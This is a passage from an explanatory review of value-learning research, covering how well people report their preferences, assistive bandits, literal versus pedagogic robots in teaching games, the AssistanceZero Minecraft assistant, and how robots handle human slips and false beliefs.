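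That explanation may be too strong. A surgeon might skip a step because she assumes the trainee knows it or does the procedure differently from her colleagues. The same article reports that surgical experts described an average of 22% more steps when prompted in structured interviews, so they could explain at least some of the missing knowledge when asked the right questions. With three surgeons in each study, the exact percentages don't mean much. The safer conclusion is that experts volunteer far less than they know.

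How much this matters depends on what the robot is trying to learn. If it has inferred the goal correctly, it can plan many of the steps itself. Leaving out decisions is a bigger problem because decisions often reveal what the expert values. For example, a barista who throws away a bad shot of espresso evidently cares more about the taste than about saving beans. If she leaves that decision out of her written instructions, the robot may serve the bad shot.

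### What people can report accurately

Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's review, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended self-reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people can reliably report information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, people can't remember it and have to infer it. In Ericsson and Simon's view, this accounts for the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found.

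The theory fits the evidence above quite well. The shoppers presumably paid attention to the knit and feel of the stockings, not to their position on the table. The surgeons had practised so much that many steps no longer needed attention. Ericsson and Simon note that a mental process repeated many times tends to become automatic and leaves few or no intermediate stages to report.

Some ways of asking people about their thinking work better than others. Researchers often wait until the end of a long session and then ask a general question, such as "How did you do these tasks?" By then people have forgotten most of the details and have to piece together an answer. Thinking aloud during the task avoids this problem, as long as people say only what they would have been thinking anyway.

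Specific answers are also more convincing than general ones. Someone who agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing. If she describes a particular goal that fits the problem and the rest of her behaviour, her answer is harder to explain unless she remembers having that goal. To learn why its owner warmed the mug, a robot should therefore ask her while she is holding it under the tap.

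Morris and colleagues tested directly whether people know how much weight they give different features, which is close to asking whether they can report θ. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality or a film's plot and dialogue. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, and compared these estimates with the ratings.

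In two experiments with homes, the average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights estimated for that person was 0.80 and 0.86. With films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding them still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. Specialists expected less accuracy. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

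The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders and got the opposite result. They showed each outsider all of one participant's choices and paid the outsider to guess the weights accurately. The participants did better than the outsiders even without this incentive. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the outsiders' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. This suggests introspection, although the participants may instead have drawn on other private knowledge about themselves, such as memories of past choices.

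Attention probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Morris and colleagues put every attribute in a table, made participants wait seven seconds before choosing, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Few everyday decisions are made this way. Someone who picks a film from its poster may not notice which features influence her. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) gives the example of familiarity, which makes people like things more, though they typically don't report it. The paper proposes testing whether training in inward attention would help people notice such influences.

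People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, such as relying on one attribute or counting the attributes on which each home was better, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum that many robots are designed around. Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate, so a robot can't use people's ratings of their own insight to decide whose reports to trust.

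Knowing how one chose is also different from knowing what one values. A woman may correctly report that she chose a flat on size alone, because comparing nine attributes was tiring, and still be miserable there because of the traffic. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), which concerns parents choosing schools, likewise separates the influence a factor has on a decision from the influence it ought to have. Morris and colleagues measured only the first, and they acknowledge that people may weigh attributes differently in real life than in the study's artificial choices.

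Designers can therefore place some trust in people's reports about features they deliberately compared, especially soon after the choice. They should put much less trust in accounts of influences people never noticed, unprompted descriptions of well-practised tasks, and after-the-fact justifications. Choices between visible outcomes are probably safer than explanations of them, but they have their own biases, such as the preference for the right-hand option in the stockings experiment. A robot can reduce this bias by varying which option appears on the right. None of these experiments tested whether people can predict what a robot will conclude from their behaviour, which is the self-knowledge that a teaching demonstration relies on most.

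### When she does not yet know what she likes

So far the human has had preferences, even if she couldn't describe them. But someone who has just moved to a new city doesn't yet know which café she likes, and has to find out by trying them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes how a robot can help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at a different unknown rate, and the player has to divide her time between trying new arms and using the one that has paid best.

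In the version that Chan and colleagues studied, the human suggests an arm in each round, based on the rewards she has seen so far. The robot then pulls either that arm or another one. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave, but the robot never sees the rewards. θ stands for the arms' payout rates, which neither player knows at the start.

If the human already knew the best arm and made only occasional random mistakes, the robot could simply pull whichever arm she had suggested most often, and its expected total regret would stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasted. No such limit is possible while the human is still learning, because even a player who sees every reward must expect regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

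The rule of following her most frequent suggestion can also fail badly when she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that instant coffee gives her a good cup half the time. Filter coffee would give her a good cup 80% of the time, but the first one she tries is bad. If she always suggests the coffee with the best average so far, she goes back to instant. Once the robot settles on instant too, she never gets another cup of filter that might change her mind. Chan and colleagues proved that a human and robot like these can get stuck on the worse option for ever.

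They also proved that a robot can avoid the trap if her most frequent suggestion is always the arm with the best average so far. The robot keeps the pair trying every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. The proportion of bad choices then falls towards zero. The robot helps by exploring more than she would and by smoothing out her random mistakes.

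A human who follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift is surprisingly helpful. If the last arm paid out, she suggests it again, and if it didn't, she suggests another at random. On her own she does poorly, because she keeps leaving good arms after a single failure. But when each reward is either 0 or 1, a robot that knows her rule can work out each reward from her next suggestion. It then has the same information as if it saw the rewards itself, and can play as well as the best possible player.

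More generally, her suggestions limit how well the robot can choose. If there are N arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, her suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated humans who played 50 rounds with four arms. Each simulated human learned in a different way. For each one, the researchers trained one robot to expect that way of learning and another to expect a human who already knew the best arm. The table shows how much reward each robot added compared with the human playing alone.

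| How the human chooses | Robot that expects this way of learning | Robot that thinks she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisily, favouring arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, a robot that ignored the human's learning was worse than no robot. A robot that accounts for learning can also do harm if it was trained for a different way of learning. One trained for win-stay-lose-shift reduced the reward of the human in the first row by 0.60. But the robot trained for the human in the first row helped all four, so it might be a reasonable default when the designer doesn't know how someone learns.

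The damage begins with her first few choices. In a separate test, a robot estimated the payout rates after watching only five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner tested, a robot that assumed the human already knew her preferences gave the true rates a lower probability density than it had before watching her.

Chan and colleagues don't give a rule for discounting early choices, but an example shows why a robot should discount them. Suppose a woman has never tried filter or instant coffee, and the robot considers it equally likely that either suits her better. The better one gives her a good cup 80% of the time and the other 40%. She picks filter at random on the first morning and follows win-stay-lose-shift after that. The first choice is no evidence of which coffee suits her better, because she was equally likely to make it either way. If she has filter again on the second morning,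 the first cup must have been good, which is twice as likely if filter suits her better. The robot should therefore raise its probability that filter suits her better from 50% to 67%. A robot that assumed she knew her preference all along, with β = 1 and a difference of one point between the coffees, would put it at 88%.

Early choices are still worth watching because they show how she reacted to what she tried. Later choices can also be unreliable. The woman who gave up on filter coffee after one bad cup might drink instant for ten years, and each morning's choice would look like further proof that she prefers it. The reliability of her choices depends on how much she has tried the alternatives. The robot can judge this more easily when it sees more than her choices. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), it also sees which class of reward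 each arm produces, so it can measure an arm's variability directly and only has to learn how much she values each class.

The robot can also give her the experience she lacks. In another version of the game, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. The robots that Chan and colleagues trained for this version first tried the arms evenly, so that the human could find out what each was like. Then they let her choose and watched, and in the last rounds they pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. A coffee robot could do the same by serving both kinds for a couple of weeks before paying much attention to what she ordered. Real people may learn in ways that none of these simulated humans did, and their tastes may change as they go, which the model doesn't allow for.

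## Do people teach when they demonstrate, and should the robot assume that they do?

Teaching by demonstration depends on guessing what the learner will conclude. People seem to do this readily, at least in simple tasks. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it.

### How showing differs from doing

In the main experiment, 60 online participants moved around a small grid towards a yellow goal tile. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants lost two points when they stepped on a dangerous tile. After a practice phase, the experimenters told participants which colours were safe in each round.

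Half of the participants received the "Do" instructions and learned that they would earn two cents per point. The others received the "Show" instructions. They earned the same rate for their own points, but they also learned that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive this learner's points as a bonus.

| Average per participant | Do | Show |
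|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. Both groups earned about the same number of points, presumably because walking on safe tiles didn't lose them any. So the experiment shows that people teach when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but not whether they would give up reward to teach, as the human does in the paperclip game.

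A simpler experiment gave people less reason to teach. The grid had three possible goals, and a learner could tell which one was right from where the demonstrator ended up. Participants who were showing a learner the goal still preferred routes that ruled out the other goals early. They had three attempts at each of two goals and took such a route in an average of 1.82 of the three, compared with 1.05 for participants who were only trying to reach the goal.

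Ho and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model of teaching. The teacher imagines an observer who assumes that she is simply doing the task, and she favours routes that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

P(route | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | route)^α

R is the true reward function, and α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative routes. The same idea explains why a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" would give the examples 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2. Drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to produce either set, but 2, 2 and 2 suggests the wrong concept.

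This model fitted the Show group better than a model of noisy planning did, and the planning model fitted the Do group better. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the extra loops. Ho and colleagues also gave both groups' routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the human is only doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the Show group's routes, so a robot can benefit from teaching without expecting it.

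### Why a robot might expect teaching

A robot that expects teaching could learn even more, because it can also draw conclusions from what a teacher would have done but didn't. A literal robot assumes that the human is just doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) calculated how much the pedagogic assumption could help in a simulated cooking game.

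The human wants a particular meal but can't or won't name it. She and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. The pair earns a reward only if they make the meal she wants.

In one example, the robot starts by believing that she wants salad, but she wants soup. At her second turn, she waits. Suppose the robot gives salad a probability of 80%, and she would certainly wait if she wanted soup. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. It might therefore expect her to wait, say, half the time if she wanted salad, leaving it to add the spinach. Her waiting raises its probability of soup only from 20% to 33%, so it adds the spinach and ruins the soup.

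A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach herself to make that clear. If it assigns only a 5% chance to her waiting when she wants salad, the probability of soup rises to 83%. Only the pedagogic robot makes the right meal, although she behaves the same way in both cases.

To find such a pair of policies, Fisac and colleagues made one change to the noisy-rationality formula, so that the value of each human action includes its effect on what the robot will believe and do. That effect depends on how the robot interprets the action, which depends on how the human chooses actions. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step searches for a choice rule for the human and an interpretation for the robot that are consistent with each other.

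With four possible recipes, the pair made the right meal this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | She does the task, literal robot | She teaches, pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The low scores at β = 1 are partly due to the scale of the rewards. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so she is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that rules it out. At β = 5 the ratio can reach 148.

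This comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show whether the human's teaching or the robot's expectation made the difference. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the two separately, which they could do because they had found a much faster way to solve these games. Earlier methods considered every possible rule for turning recipes into human actions. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules at each step. Because the human knows the recipe, the new algorithm can fix a plan for the robot and then work out her best action directly. In a game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from over six minutes to about a tenth of a second.

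Waiting is also a signal in this game. In one solution, the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but any ingredient she could usefully add to a sandwich would also go into the soup.

The next table shows how often simulated pairs made the right one of four recipes.

| Human's behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational doer | Robot expects a noisy doer |
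|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does the task, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does the task, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affected success far more than the robot's model of her did. Averaged over the four robots, success was 94% with a rational teacher and 91% with a noisy one. When the human just did the task, it was 70% if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots scored 76% or 77%, and the fourth scored 66%. Even a literal robot succeeded every time with a rational teacher if it expected people to choose reliably. A follow-up with more kinds of simulated human, including some with a habit of waiting, had similar results.

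Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked on a screen with a pedagogic robot and a literal one, once each with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would just watch. The pedagogic robot did clearly better only with five recipes, and its advantage across all the games was marginally significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people preferred the pedagogic robot.

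The labels make these results hard to apply to ordinary users, who won't usually know how a robot interprets their actions. The labels may also have influenced the ratings. But many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests people may teach a robot even when they know it isn't designed to expect teaching.

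### What happens when the robot is wrong about her

A designer can't be sure whether a given user will teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to expect teaching from someone who is just doing the task or to fail to expect it from someone who is teaching.

Their example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a human who is just doing the task is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, and a teacher always takes the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the robot sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot then assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is, which is too strong a conclusion if she wasn't teaching.

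To put numbers on the two mistakes, suppose the robot can stay on the pavement for a reward of 0, cut across a corner of the lawn, or walk straight across. Cutting the corner earns 3 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. Walking straight across earns 4 or −5. Both robots walk straight across after seeing her on the grass. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot cuts the corner, because a one-in-three chance of 3 outweighs a two-in-three chance of −1. The pedagogic robot stays on the pavement. The average rewards are:

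| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| She does the task | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in this order, apart from ties, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ be a human who does the task and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to her. Let H₁ be a human who teaches R₀, and R₁ the pedagogic robot, which is the best response to H₁. If U is the payoff, then

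U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.
2. H₁ chooses her behaviour to help R₀, so she does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does.

The proof allows the human's teaching to be imperfect, as long as it works at least as well with a literal robot as just doing the task would.

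The ranking shows which mismatch is worse, but the choice of which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, if a fraction q of people teach, the pedagogic robot earns 1 + q on average and the literal robot earns 1.25 + 0.25q, so the pedagogic robot is better whenever more than a third of people teach.

### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan therefore gave each coloured-tile demonstration from the 60 people in *Showing versus Doing* to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot. They measured how often each robot picked the correct reward function out of eight. The pedagogic robot assumed that the human wanted points and also valued increasing a literal robot's belief in the correct reward function. They took the settings for this model of the human from a later study by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to match people's behaviour.

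The literal robot did better with people who were just doing the task, as the ranking predicts. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The safest reading is that expecting teaching brought no benefit even when people had instructions to teach. The pedagogic robot did better when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was the difference between the model and real people.

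Part of the gap may be because some people who were supposed to teach didn't. The teaching model fit better than the model of doing the task for only 70% of the Show group. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have also departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. They regard these unknown departures as the best reason to prefer a literal robot. A designer could add a departure she knew about to the human model, but not one she hadn't thought of.

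The evidence comes from one task, with eight possible goals and one model of teaching. The literal robot learned more from people who were trying to teach than from people who weren't, so the evidence doesn't count against teaching itself.

### Why better predictions can lead to worse conclusions

Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a mixed model, in which the human sometimes teaches and sometimes just does the task. This model predicted the Show group's moves far better than either pure model did, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rewards.

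They proved that a model can even predict behaviour better and infer goals worse. Their numbers can describe a robot that has to tell whether a cook wants soup or salad. It has records of nine cooks. Three wanted soup, of whom two chopped tomatoes and one waited. Six wanted salad, of whom four chopped spinach and two waited. Consider two models of how cooks behave:

| | Chance that she waits if she wants soup | Chance that she waits if she wants salad |
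|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both models, a cook who doesn't wait chops tomatoes for soup or spinach for salad. Model A matches the records exactly and gives the recorded behaviour four times the probability that Model B does.

The robot infers the recipe using Bayes' rule and starts by treating soup and salad as equally likely. Chopping identifies the recipe under either model, so only waiting is ambiguous. After a cook waits, the robot still considers the two recipes equally likely under Model A, but gives salad a probability of 2/3 under Model B. Two of the three cooks who waited wanted salad, so the joint probability of the nine correct recipes is higher under Model B (14.8%) than under Model A (12.5%).

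Model B does better here because its error cancels an error in the robot's prior. The robot assumed that the recipes were equally common, but twice as many cooks wanted salad. The example shows that improving a robot's predictions can make its conclusions worse when some of its assumptions are wrong. It doesn't support using false models in general, because with the correct prior Model A would score 14.8% and Model B 12.8%.

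A human model predicts well if it gives high probabilities to what people actually do, but inference depends on how those probabilities differ from one goal to another. Learning that people slow down at corners might help a robot predict their movements much better, but if they slow down whatever their goals are, this won't help it infer those goals. Designers could instead fit the human model to recover known goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because each adjustment to the model requires a sum over all possible goals.

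### Codes that carry more and fail worse

Teaching can go further than exaggerating what an expert would do. Hadfield-Menell described the extreme case to Filan. A human who doesn't care about the practice task can ignore it and use her actions as a code for θ. In a maze, for example, left and right could stand for 0 and 1. She can convey anything she is able to encode.

The trouble, as in the lava game, is that the robot has to know the code. In Hadfield-Menell's view, this replaces the problem of specifying preferences with the problem of specifying how to specify them, and a robot that gets the code wrong can do arbitrarily badly.

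The office-supplies game illustrates the danger. The human could spell out θ in binary by making ten items, with a staple for 0 and a paperclip for 1. Ten items can distinguish 1,024 values of θ, whereas an expert demonstration shows only which item she prefers. If she wants nothing but staples, θ is 0 and she makes ten staples. A robot that reads staples as 1 and paperclips as 0 concludes that θ is almost 1 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worthless to her, while a literal robot would have made 90 staples.

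Ordinary demonstration carries less information but tolerates mistakes better. It only requires people to do roughly what they want, and the harm from a mistake depends on how bad the mistake was. In the code, by contrast, a mistake on the first item shifts the robot's estimate of θ by a half, however careful the demonstrator is with the other nine.

Fisac and colleagues note that their solution may not be unique either. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object, so a robot that knows what people find obvious is more likely to guess right. The loops over safe tiles in *Showing versus Doing* hardly depend on a convention, because standing on an orange tile is evidence that orange is safe whether or not the robot expects teaching.

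### Learning the human model from data

A designer can record how people behave with a helper instead of deciding in advance whether they teach. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for AssistanceZero, their Minecraft building assistant, by recording 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

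They then compared eight models of the human. In two, she chose actions to earn reward, and one of these was approximately noisy rationality. Three only imitated the recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model and real players building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
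|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

Noisy rationality, the standard assumption in value-learning games, was by far the worst at predicting real players. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. The models that combined imitation with planning predicted slightly less well but generally produced the best assistants, which matches Milli and Dragan's finding that the best predictor wasn't the most useful model for the robot.

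AssistanceZero treats the chosen human model as fixed and looks for the best response to it. A neural network predicts each block of the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Keeping prediction separate from choice was important. A standard learning algorithm that had to learn both at once learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points.

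If the recorded players sometimes acted to inform their helper, the human model can learn to imitate this even if nobody labels it as teaching. The assistant did learn to interpret corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

In a study, human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This suggests that a robot can be useful without a theory of teaching, but the ratings don't measure how much of its success came from players' attempts to teach. The human model is also fixed, so it doesn't allow for people who change their behaviour as they learn how the assistant works.

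### Two proofs from July 2026

Two papers from July 2026 prove more than this but also assume more about the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac, defends the pedagogic robot and replies directly to Milli and Dragan. Its example is the block-building game, where goal A is to put both remaining blocks at the side and goal B is to put one at the side and one on top. As before, the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%, so a literal robot always builds B.

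The pedagogic robot instead works out how she would teach a slightly noisy literal robot. If the literal robot never made mistakes, both positions would lead to B, so she would have no reason to prefer either. A noisy one is less sure after she puts her block at the side, so it is more likely to put its own block there too, which she needs for A. For B, she does better to put her block on top. "Side" therefore comes to mean A and "top" to mean B, although the players never agreed on this.

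The more reliably the human chooses, the more the robot can rely on this code. With β = 1 for the imagined robot and β = 5 for the human, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 20% to 71%, while the literal robot's probability for A never exceeds 33%. If the human's β is only 1, the same block raises the probability only to 31%, so the robot still builds B.

The same game shows how a wrong assumption can make the robot less accurate. Suppose the human is an expert who isn't teaching, and she wants A 20% of the time. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. A pedagogic robot that relies fully on the code always gets A right, but when she wants B, she happens to put her block at the side half the time, and the robot gets it wrong. It is right only 60% of the time overall, as Milli and Dragan's ranking would suggest.

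Lazarski and Fisac answer that a pedagogic robot gives people more control. Someone who wants A can't get it from the literal robot, but she can get either structure from the pedagogic robot once she understands the code. This is a good reason to prefer the pedagogic robot when people use it often enough to notice how it responds. The literal robot may be safer with a first-time user. Lazarski and Fisac test their method only on this computed example, without human participants.

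In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, the players can develop a convention through repeated play. The human's θ can change from round to round. She sees it and acts, and the robot sees her action and responds. Unlike the robots in most value-learning games, this one then sees the reward, so it can learn by trial and error the best response to each of her actions.

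The human follows an algorithm too. In each round she uses the past values of θ to calculate a good pair of policies for both players and plays her own policy from that pair. The proof works because she changes her policy rarely and the robot adapts quickly when she does. Over T rounds, the players' total shortfall from the paper's benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her spell out a new policy for the robot, the shortfall grows roughly as √T. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

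It is an open question whether players can match the faster rate without agreeing on a code. The result is also a guarantee about two algorithms, and few people could do the calculations required of the human. It is more directly useful when the "human" is a program, or as a standard for judging how well people do.

### Training people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human teach better instead of building a robot that relies on fragile assumptions about her. They wonder whether simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach.

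*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) tests a direct way of doing this. In its simulations, every demonstration completed the task, but variations in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore judged demonstrations by how well a robot performed after learning from them, and used the results to provide visual guidance through augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a person's view of the world.

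In a study with 20 novices, the benefit lasted after the guidance ended. Robots that learned from trained people succeeded more often than those that learned from untrained people, by 63 percentage points at moving blocks and by 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained group still had an advantage of 24 points on a new obstacle-avoidance task and 39 points on average with unfamiliar fruits. These people were teaching robots a known task, and success at that is easier to check than whether a robot has understood what someone values. But the gains came from changing how people demonstrated, which didn't require anyone to guess whether a particular person was teaching.

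## What does the robot learn when the human errs?

So far, most of the human's mistakes have been random, like knocking the spoon off the counter. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but when she makes the same mistake every time, the robot takes each repetition as further evidence of what she wants. Someone who puts off going to the dentist week after week behaves much like someone who doesn't care about her teeth. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination first among the irrationalities that are hard to model as true preferences plus noise.

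### Random slips

When the human slips through haste, distraction or a clumsy hand, the robot may briefly conclude that she prefers whatever she picked by accident. In the earlier coffee example, three mornings of filter in a row made the robot 95% sure that she preferred it to instant. Each morning of filter multiplies the odds that she prefers filter by e, about 2.7, and each morning of instant divides them by the same number, so the robot only has to track how many more times she has chosen filter than instant.

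With β at 1, as in that example, a lead of three takes 6.5 mornings on average because she sometimes slips. With β at 0.5, she makes filter only 62% of the time. Each morning is also weaker evidence, so the robot needs a lead of six, which takes 24.5 mornings on average. If she slips on the first morning, the robot may start out wrong, but good choices outnumber slips in the long run and correct the error.

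*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a game where the human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. When the simulated human was noisier, the robot took longer to learn θ, but it eventually improved on her orders by more because more of them were bad.

They also proved that some robots can get β wrong without harm. Suppose a robot has no prior and picks the θ that makes her orders most probable. If it overestimates β, it infers that all her preferences are weaker by the same factor, so it still ranks the options correctly. A robot that combines her orders with a prior lacks this protection, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

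*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or who acts more or less randomly than the robot assumes. The reward she loses grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Gross slips, such as putting a block far from the structure in the block-building game, are harder to handle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* leaves them out of its analysis because noisy rationality makes them exponentially unlikely under every goal. A robot that saw one would typically lose confidence in its model and do nothing.

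### False beliefs about how the world works

A person can plan carefully and still act badly because she is wrong about what her actions will do. A robot that knows the facts and assumes she does too will conclude that she wanted the result she got.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a simple example. A woman wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid as quickly as possible. She believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a path to the left edge. In fact, the left edge is a dead end. The robot knows this, so it infers from her preference that there must be a large reward there.

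They propose that the robot score each path s₀, …, s_T by two quantities:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The robot explains the human's choices with two quantities, the reward along a path, given by a reward function r, and the reward she expects after the path ends, V. When the robot fits both to her choices, her mistake about the grid changes V but leaves r correct. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works for a broad class of preferences even when her expectations are wrong. The robot can then plan with r and its own knowledge of the grid.

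Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to learn people's false beliefs directly. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers looked for game physics under which the players' key presses would have been close to ideal. With the physics they found, the game ran more slowly than the real one.

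The robot used this version to help the player. At each key press, it worked out where the spacecraft would have gone under the physics the player seemed to have in mind, then took the action that would bring it there under the real physics. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and half the players did these in the reverse order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

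On a scale from 1 to 7, players' agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 with help. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that wasn't statistically significant. This difference makes sense because the robot was overriding their key presses to give them what they meant. But the spacecraft also moved 30% more slowly with help, which alone may have made the game easier. Nobody knows what the players believed about the game's physics, so their success is only indirect evidence that the robot had learned their beliefs.

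To test whether the robot could learn what people value, which the Lunar Lander study didn't do, Reddy and colleagues used a simulated user on a grid of 49 cells who was wrong about what the buttons did. For example, she might press "left" to go left but move down instead, so that she seemed to want to go down. Standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from her. It learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated what she thought the buttons did and gave it that estimate.

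The method needs practice tasks, preferably several, whose rewards the designer already knows. With only one, the robot could explain anything the human did by supposing she thought every button led straight to the target. The method also assumes that her beliefs stay the same, which is more plausible for someone who has practised than for a beginner.

A robot that recognises a false belief can sometimes just correct it. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a test in which David wants an apple but is wrong about where it is. The robot should stay silent while his mistake is harmless, but take the apple out of the refrigerator once the mistake stops him from finding it.

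### Inability

Early critics of CIRL raised a different kind of error, in which a person knows what she wants but can't get it. Suppose a woman wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but gives up because she can't do it without a hint. The robot could solve it outright. In CIRL, however, the robot interprets her actions as those of an ideal player, who would have written down the solution if she wanted the puzzle solved. So the robot concludes that she doesn't want it solved.

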